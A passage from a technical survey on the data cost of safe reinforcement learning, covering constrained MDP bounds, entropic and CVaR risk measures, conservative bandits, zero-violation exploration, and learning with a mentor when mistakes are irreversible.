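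The first row comes from Liu, Yang and Vaswani's *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025). Neither rate depends on the number of states. They also prove a more general result for any method that solves ordinary MDPs and evaluates policies with an error of at most f, when it is used inside a loop that adjusts the penalty for violating the constraint. Under relaxed feasibility, the reward shortfall is at most 4f and the violation is at most 6f. Under strict feasibility, the bound on the shortfall rises to 16f/(ζ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9, ζ = 1 and f = 0.001, the two shortfall bounds are 0.004 and 0.16. The larger bound under strict feasibility in their analysis therefore comes from the constraint and not from the method used to solve the MDP.

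Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved the rates for m constraints. The relaxed rate grows in proportion to m and the strict rate in proportion to m³, so five constraints multiply them by 5 and 125. The cubic factor arises partly because the proof has to cover every combination of Lagrange multipliers on a grid, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with m. They suspect that the cubic factor is unnecessary, because an earlier method by Bai and colleagues needs on the order of mSAH⁶/(ε²ζ²) queries. At H = 10, this is fewer than the strict rate requires once there are four constraints.

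For relaxed feasibility, the factor of m may be avoidable. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound on the number of queries that grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints, because the same transition data are used to estimate every cost. With 8 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, going from one constraint to 100 raises the bound by about 29%. However, the bound grows with S² instead of S.

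More constraints can also reduce ζ, which is now the largest margin that one policy can leave on every constraint at once. Suppose one policy stays 1 below the first limit and exactly meets the second, and another does the reverse. If the only policies are these two and their mixtures, an equal mixture leaves the largest margin, 0.5 on each limit. So ζ is 0.5, although it would be 1 for either constraint alone. This raises the strict rate by a factor of 4, before any factor for m.

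The last row is for problems that never restart, where reward and cost are long-run averages per step. Wei, Li and Yang (2025) proved these rates in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*. B bounds the expected time before a policy settles into the states it will keep revisiting. L bounds how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost, beyond any difference in the long-run average. The ratio of the two rates is 1/ζ², which is consistent with the episodic result because ζ is now a margin per step. For example, a margin of 1 over an episode of 10 steps is 0.1 per step, and both formulas give a ratio of 100.

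Wei and colleagues assume that the user can supply bounds on B, L and ζ, and that the variance of every policy's discounted total satisfies a further condition. They prove a lower bound that matches the strict rate, but the full bound covers only methods that query every state-action pair equally often. For methods that choose their queries adaptively, they prove only the part of the bound that involves L.

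### Objectives that magnify rare outcomes

Another way to make a policy safer is to give bad outcomes more weight in the objective. The entropic risk measure replaces the expected total reward with

(1/β) × ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the total reward in an episode and E denotes an average over episodes. A negative β makes the learner risk-averse. Suppose a policy earns 10 in nearly every episode but earns nothing in one episode in 22,000. Its expected reward is less than 0.0005 below 10, but at β = −1 its entropic value is only about 9.3. To evaluate this policy, a learner has to play enough episodes to see failures that rare.

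Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, worked out how much data this takes in live episodes. For small ε, any identification method needs, on some MDP, at least on the order of

(SAH log(1/δ)/(β²ε²)) × (e^(|β|G) − 1)²/e^(|β|G)

episodes, where G is the largest total reward that an episode can give. Their algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors. As β approaches zero, the expression approaches SAHG² log(1/δ)/ε², which is the usual worst-case rate when G is about H. The table shows how much more data the formula requires at G = 10 than at β = 0.

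| β | Data relative to β = 0 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.1 times |
| −0.5 | 5.9 times |
| −1 | 220 times |
| −2 | 1.2 million times |

Regret and identification again agree in the worst case. Earlier results suggested otherwise because their analysis of regret was loose. Converting those earlier regret bounds gives a sample complexity with a factor of e^(2|β|H), which is the square of the exponential factor that identification needs when G is close to H. Essakine and Vernade also prove a tighter regret bound for a version of their algorithm that never stops. The leading term of this bound grows with the square root of the exponential factor for identification, so converting the bound gives that same factor.

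*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies a family of risk measures that includes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. The analysis uses a simulator and applies the risk measure at every step. Applying it only to the total reward can allow a policy to visit dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole run stays acceptable. For CVaR, the data needed grows as 1/τ², so preparing for the worst 1% of outcomes takes 100 times as much data as preparing for the worst 10%.

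No amount of data is enough for some measures in the family. One of them values a policy by its worst possible outcome. A learner cannot rule out a disaster too rare to have appeared in its samples, however many it has. Mortensen and Talebi prove that the same problem affects every measure in the family whose utility function assigns minus infinity to some losses.

### What a limit on average cost leaves out

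The same problem arises when a policy must never enter a certain state. The limit is then zero, so ζ is also zero and the strict rate is infinite. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues simulated such a case on a nine-square grid with one forbidden square. Their methods could handle it because they require only relaxed feasibility, which allows the final policy to enter the forbidden square occasionally.

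A limit above zero constrains the average cost over episodes, not the cost of each episode. With a limit of 1, a policy that incurs a cost of 10 in one episode out of ten and no cost in the others counts as safe. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues warn that even a small fraction of time in a bad state may be completely unacceptable, for example if it trips the breakers in a power system.

Mixtures make this worse. The robot's best mixture uses the fast policy in one episode in five, and those episodes have an expected cost of three times the limit. In the average-reward setting of Wei and colleagues, the user draws one policy from the mixture at the start and never switches. If that policy exceeds the limit, it does so permanently, even though the mixture satisfies strict feasibility.

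A user who cares about individual episodes can define the cost as 1 if anything goes wrong in an episode and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of an unsafe episode. But a limit of 1% means that ζ is at most 0.01, and with 10 steps the ratio H²/ζ² is at least a million. This ratio probably overstates the extra data needed, because a rare cost of at most 1 varies much less than the general bound allows. The guarantee would still cover only the final policy, so the learner may exceed the limit while it explores.

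All these results also assume that the cost measures the harm the user wants to avoid, and that the learner observes this cost correctly. If the robot's sensors miss a tenth of the steps it spends in the corridor, a policy with a recorded cost of 1 has a true cost of about 1.11. This error is more than ten times the accuracy that strict feasibility requires at ζ = 1 in the first table, and collecting more episodes does not reduce it.

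## What it costs to stay safe while learning

A learner judged only on its final policy is not penalised for bad actions while learning. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' first example, the quickest way to study the rare state is to take a first action that loses one unit of reward each time, and an identification method takes it about 300 times. If each loss is an injured patient or a crashed vehicle, a guarantee on the final policy does not prevent the harm done during learning. A low-regret learner takes that action less often, but a regret bound still allows a few severe losses. Safety during learning is therefore a separate requirement. Meeting it can require little sacrifice when episodes restart and the learner begins with a policy known to be safe. When some mistakes are permanent, no learner can meet it by trial and error alone.

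### What counts as staying safe

Suppose again that each policy π has an expected cost V_c(π) per episode, with a limit b. Liu and colleagues, in their work on constrained MDPs, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over K episodes:

- Cumulative violation is max{0, Σₖ [V_c(πₖ) − b]}, so cautious episodes can offset unsafe ones.
- Hard violation is Σₖ max{0, V_c(πₖ) − b}, so they cannot.

A learner has zero violation if V_c(πₖ) ≤ b in every episode. Usually this has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run.

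The delivery robot from the previous section has a cost limit of 1 per episode, a fast policy with an expected cost of 3 and a cautious one with an expected cost of 0.5. If it plays the fast policy in every fifth episode and the cautious one in the rest, its total expected cost over five episodes is 5, so its cumulative violation is zero. Its hard violation is 2 for every five episodes, or 400 after 1,000 episodes. Liu and colleagues' algorithm bounds only cumulative violation, so it allows unsafe episodes.

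Even zero violation limits only the expected cost. The robot's best mixture picks the fast policy with probability 0.2 and has zero violation, because its expected cost is exactly 1 in every episode.

A different requirement compares the learner's reward with that of a trusted baseline policy π_b, such as the one a company already uses. After every episode k, the learner's total must satisfy

V(π₁) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) × k × V(π_b),

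where α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the user is willing to lose.

### Exploring within the baseline's margin

A learner that knows nothing about its environment cannot avoid violations from the first episode, so zero-violation methods assume a baseline whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin κ. The learner can spend this margin on exploration. If no episode can cost more than C, it can play any policy at all with probability x and the baseline otherwise, as long as

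(1 − x)(b − κ) + xC ≤ b, or x ≤ κ/(C − b + κ).

The robot's cautious policy has a margin of 0.5, and a 10-step episode has a cost of at most 10. The robot can therefore explore freely in about one episode in 19 before it has learned anything. As it learns which policies are low-cost, it can explore with them much more often.

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, built an algorithm called Tabular-SWEET on this idea. The learner explores without seeing rewards but is given the cost function, the baseline and κ. Total reward and total cost in an episode are each at most 1.

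1. It plays its current policy for one episode, beginning with the baseline, and updates its estimates of the transition probabilities.
2. For each policy π it computes U(π), an upper bound on the error in the policy's estimated value that holds for every reward or cost function. U is large for policies that often lead to little-visited states and actions.
3. It keeps playing the baseline until the baseline's estimated cost plus U is below b − κ/2.
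4. From then on, it considers every policy whose estimated cost plus U is at most b, and plays the one with the largest U.
5. It stops when that largest U falls below a threshold. Given a reward function and perhaps a new cost limit, it recommends the policy with the highest estimated reward among those it can show to be within the limit.

Exploration inside the safe set also provides enough information about policies outside it. A risky policy can be mixed with the baseline, with a share x small enough to keep the mixture safe. Huang and colleagues define the uncertainty U so that the mixture's U is at least x times the risky policy's. U has this property because of a new clipping rule, which caps the value of a state instead of the value of each action. Once U is at most 0.001 for every safe policy, a risky policy that can have a 5% share in a safe mixture has a U of at most 0.02.

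If the final policy has no cost limit, the algorithm needs on the order of

(HS²A/ζ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

episodes, up to logarithms and for moderate δ. Here ζ, the Slater constant, is the safest policy's margin, so it is at least as large as κ. Without any constraint, the algorithm needs HS²A/ε², which was the best known rate for reward-free exploration. If the final policy also has to respect a limit, εζ_min replaces ε, where ζ_min is a lower bound on the Slater constants of all the limits involved.

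The claim of "nearly no additional sample complexity" thus depends on the margins. The table compares the bound with the unconstrained rate at ε = 0.01 and b = 0.5. The last column is for a cruder method. In each episode, the learner runs an ordinary reward-free method with the probability x given above, and plays the baseline otherwise. This also keeps every episode's expected cost within the limit, but it multiplies the number of episodes by 1/x.

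| Safest policy's margin ζ | Baseline's margin κ | Huang and colleagues' bound | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.2 times | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 20 times | 101 times |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 420 times | 11 times |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 200,000 times | 101 times |

Tabular-SWEET has the better guarantee when some policies are much safer than the baseline, because it learns to explore with them, but the coin toss does better when the baseline is the safest policy. Safety therefore does not require the factor 1/ζ² in this setting.

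The coin toss also shows that this kind of safety can be weak. If the limit on the probability of a crash is 1% and the baseline crashes in 0.5% of episodes, a learner with zero violation may crash 1,000 times in 100,000 episodes, twice as often as the baseline.

### Low regret with zero violation

Requiring zero violation also raises the regret of a learner that is judged on the reward it earns while learning. If its estimates of expected cost may be wrong by u, it can stay safe by playing the baseline with probability about u/κ. Each baseline episode loses at most H, so the added loss averages at most about Hu/κ per episode. Since u shrinks roughly as 1/√k after k episodes, the total added loss over K episodes grows as √K/κ.

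Huang and colleagues report that C-UCRL, from 2020, has zero violation and regret of order K^(3/4) when the transitions are known. OptPess-LP, from 2021, reduced the regret to order H²√(S³AK)/κ. Liu and colleagues quote √(S²AH⁶K)/κ for another method that starts with a safe policy. With S = 8 states, A = 4 actions and H = 10 steps, and constants set to 1, the last bound is 16,000√K/κ. Regret cannot exceed 10K, so the bound is informative only after about 10 million episodes at κ = 0.5 and about a billion at κ = 0.05.

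### Never much worse than the baseline

The baseline requirement is easiest to analyse in bandits. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The bandit has a default arm with average reward μ₀ and A alternatives. The paper's method, Conservative UCB, tracks a budget equal to the reward earned so far minus (1 − α)μ₀ per round. Each round on the default arm adds αμ₀ to the budget, and each round on an arm with zero reward subtracts (1 − α)μ₀. At α = 0.1, nine rounds on the default arm therefore offset one round on a zero-reward arm.

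In each round, the ordinary UCB algorithm proposes an arm. The learner computes a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be after playing it. If this is not negative, it plays the arm, and otherwise it plays the default. With high probability it never breaks the constraint, and its regret is of order

√(nA) + A/(αμ₀),

up to logarithms. The first term is the usual worst-case regret over n rounds. The second is the price of caution, and it hardly depends on n. With four alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the first term is 2,000. The second is 80 at α = 0.1 and 8,000 at α = 0.001.

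A simpler method plays the default arm until its budget can cover any losses that UCB could later incur. This multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), to 40,000 at α = 0.1. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in long enough runs, every method has regret of at least about A/(51.5αμ₀) on some bandit, so no method can avoid high regret on every bandit when α is small. If α is of order 1/n, the budget covers only a constant number of exploratory rounds, however long the run. The added regret is smaller on bandits where the default arm is nearly optimal and the alternatives are clearly worse, because the learner soon discards the alternatives and loses little by playing the default arm to rebuild its budget.

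The lower bound holds even if the constraint applies only at the end of the run, so enforcing it throughout doesn't worsen the worst-case rate. However, in simulations with a default average of 0.5 and alternatives of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, a method that enforced the constraint only at the end had low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds.

Late in a run, the constraint can become too loose to give any protection. Suppose the default has mean reward 0.5 and α = 0.1, so the constraint requires an average of at least 0.45 per round. After a million rounds on an arm with mean reward 0.6, the learner has a surplus of 0.15 per round, or 150,000. The constraint would then allow about 333,000 consecutive rounds with no reward. UCB would not use the surplus this way, but an identification method might, because its objective does not count reward earned during learning.

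*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the constraint to actions described by features, so the learner can use what it observes about one action to judge others.

### The same constraint in an MDP

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the constraint is harder even to define in an MDP. An action may look harmless at first but lead to states from which even the baseline does badly. No algorithm can guarantee a constraint on the rewards actually received, because even the optimal policy can receive low rewards by chance. They therefore compare the expected rewards of the policies played with those of the baseline. In the episodic case, this constraint is the inequality given earlier.

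Their episodic method adapts UCBVI by adding a pessimistic estimate of each policy's value. It falls back on the baseline in at most on the order of

H⁵S²A log(K)/(α r (Δ_b + αr))

episodes, where r is the lowest average reward of any action and Δ_b is the baseline's shortfall from the optimal policy. If the baseline is clearly suboptimal, dividing a small α by 10 multiplies this number by about 10. If the baseline is optimal, it multiplies it by 100, but the extra baseline episodes then lose nothing. The bound grows only logarithmically with K but starts very high. With 8 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, α = r = 0.1 and Δ_b = 1, it is about 2.5 billion episodes before the logarithm.

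Garcelon and colleagues proved regret of order √T over T steps for a second algorithm, CUCRL2, which handles problems that never restart. They tested it on an inventory problem with room for six items, where the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint. The unconstrained UCRL2 often did in its first 15,000 steps, but it reached good policies sooner.

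Under the constraint, a low-regret learner gives up an additive amount of reward, whereas a learner that has to identify a policy must spread its informative but poor actions over a longer run. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' example, suppose the baseline starts with the good action and then chooses at random, which earns 1.55. Starting with the poor action instead earns 1 less, so the learner can do this in a fraction 1.55α of episodes. If it is given this information and needs 300 visits to each second-step state, the number of episodes depends on α as follows.

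| Permitted loss α | Episodes |
|---|---|
| 0.32 or more | 600 |
| 0.1 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 11,800 |
| 0.001 | 26,000 |
| 0 | 30,000 |

The last row shows how long a learner takes if it never uses the poor action. As the permitted loss shrinks, safe identification therefore loses the advantage that direct exploration had over low-regret learning.

### When a mistake is permanent

All these methods rely on the agent being able to recover from mistakes, either because episodes restart or, in the proof for CUCRL2, because every policy eventually visits every state. Neither condition holds when the damage is permanent, as when a robot drives off a cliff.

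One permanent mistake is enough to make safe learning by trial and error impossible. Suppose a known safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per round for ever. There are also A unfamiliar actions, each of which the learner can take only once because its effect is permanent. One of them leads to a reward of 0 for ever and the others to a reward of 1 for ever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which one is bad.

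1. Until the learner tries an unfamiliar action, its data are the same whichever one is bad. Let q be the probability that it ever tries one.
2. Averaged over the A possible positions of the bad action, the chance of disaster is q/A. For at least one position, it is therefore q/A or more.
3. To keep this below δ, the learner must have q ≤ Aδ. It then stays with the safe action with probability at least 1 − Aδ and loses 0.5 in every round.

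With ten unfamiliar actions and δ = 0.01, a safe learner's expected regret over a million rounds is at least 450,000. If the learner ignores safety and picks one of the ten at random in the first round, it has a 10% chance of disaster and an expected regret of about 100,000. Either way, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The known safe action doesn't help, because playing it gives no information about the others.

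*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions and no safe option, where every learner has linear regret in at least one of two environments. Kosoy also notes that learners with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. If one of ten actions in a state is fatal and a learner picks among them at random 1% of the time, the learner has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 visits to that state and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

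Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove more generally that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach any state in which it would be destroyed. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its behaviour approaches the best possible from wherever it finds itself, in every environment of a very broad class. Such an agent must try everything infinitely often, because an action that has always been bad might become good later. The main theorem assumes that the environment offers no "heaven", roughly a way to secure nearly the highest possible reward for ever. Even without this assumption, the conclusion applies to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

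The result is a strong objection to asymptotic optimality as a goal, but it is weaker as a prediction about practical systems, because their designers can settle for good performance in a narrower class of environments. Asymptotic optimality also does not penalise the damage itself, since once an agent is in a state where all actions are equally bad, whatever it does from there is optimal.

### Asking a mentor

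A learner can avoid trying a dangerous action if someone else can tell it what to do. In Kosoy's model, the learner can hand over any decision to an advisor, whose action it then observes. The advisor never enters a trap, and it takes the best action with probability above some ε, but it may otherwise perform poorly. The learner starts with N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true.

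1. At the start of each interval, the learner draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the policy that is best under it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise it lets the advisor act.
3. It updates the probabilities and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

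With a discount factor γ, the learner effectively plans over T = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Its regret is of order T^(3/4), and with high probability the number of times it calls the advisor is of order T^(1/4). When T is a million, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(1/4) is about 32. Regret is measured against the best policy, so the learner can become much better than its advisor.

The regret bound also grows as N^(3/2), so the omitted factors are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and non-fatal errors that lose about nine steps' reward, the bound is informative only for T above roughly 320 million, even with its constant set to 1. It also applies only to finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

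Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations. In each round, the learner sees an input of n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor. It aims to avoid catastrophe over the whole run nearly as well as the mentor would. They assume that what the learner learned from the mentor in one situation remains nearly as safe in similar ones, which they call local generalisation.

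This assumption alone is not enough. They prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor never would. In their construction, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many short sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks a question in only 1,000 of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and is wrong about half the time. If the steepest change in risk is 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000.

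The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. For n = 1, the added risk of catastrophe then falls as T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows as T^(5/6), up to logarithms and other factors. Over a million rounds, T^(−1/3) is 0.01 and T^(5/6) is 100,000.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to MDPs that never restart, where the learner must earn reward as well as survive. The learner asks k questions at random times to learn to imitate the mentor. It also asks unless the mentor, answering an earlier question about a situation within distance r, took the action the learner now plans. The following calculation leaves out logarithms and the complexity of the policy class.

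- The random questions limit the number of mistakes to about T/k.
- Each mistake happens in a familiar situation, so it adds a risk of at most about r. The total risk is about rT/k.
- Covering n-dimensional space at distance r takes about 1/rⁿ further questions.

Setting r = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) makes the total risk T^(−1/(2n+2)). A catastrophe loses at most T, so the regret relative to the mentor is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of questions is of the same order. An earlier regret bound for infinite state spaces, under a similar smoothness assumption, has the same exponent but requires every error to be recoverable. With a mentor, the learner can therefore achieve the same regret rate in T even when mistakes can be permanent.

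For most realistic problems, this rate is barely better than asking every time. The table gives the share of steps on which the learner asks, with all other factors set to 1.

| Dimension n | Share of questions over a million steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing records of the mentor's behaviour could greatly reduce these numbers, since the learner would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

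A mentor may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can abstain instead. The learner has a policy that works well on familiar inputs and unpredictably on others, so it acts only when the input is close enough to what it knows. Plaut proves guarantees for inputs drawn from any fixed distribution. Abstaining is only an option where doing nothing is safe, as it is for a system that recommends treatments but not for a car on a motorway.

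### Beyond small tables

Most of the guarantees with a baseline apply to small tables of states, where a learner can count its visits and calculate how wrong its estimates might be. Huang and colleagues also prove a version for low-rank MDPs, in which d unknown features determine the transitions. It needs on the order of

(H³d⁴A²/(κ²ζ²)) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

episodes if the final policy has no cost limit. The baseline's margin now affects the leading term, so a margin ten times smaller requires at least 100 times as many episodes. The proof also assumes a finite list of models that includes the true one, and a procedure that always finds the model on the list that best fits the data.

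Users have no way to check that a large neural network satisfies either assumption. A zero-violation method needs a valid upper bound on the cost of every policy it plays. If the bound is too low for even one policy, the method may play that policy and break the limit. Methods that ask for help need a reliable test for unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume a perfect test, acknowledge that building one remains a major open problem, and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their guarantee covers unlimited state spaces, but only for a learner that can measure how similar two situations are in the respects that matter for safety. A learned system would have to get that measure from data, and an error in it could keep the system from asking for help when it needed to.
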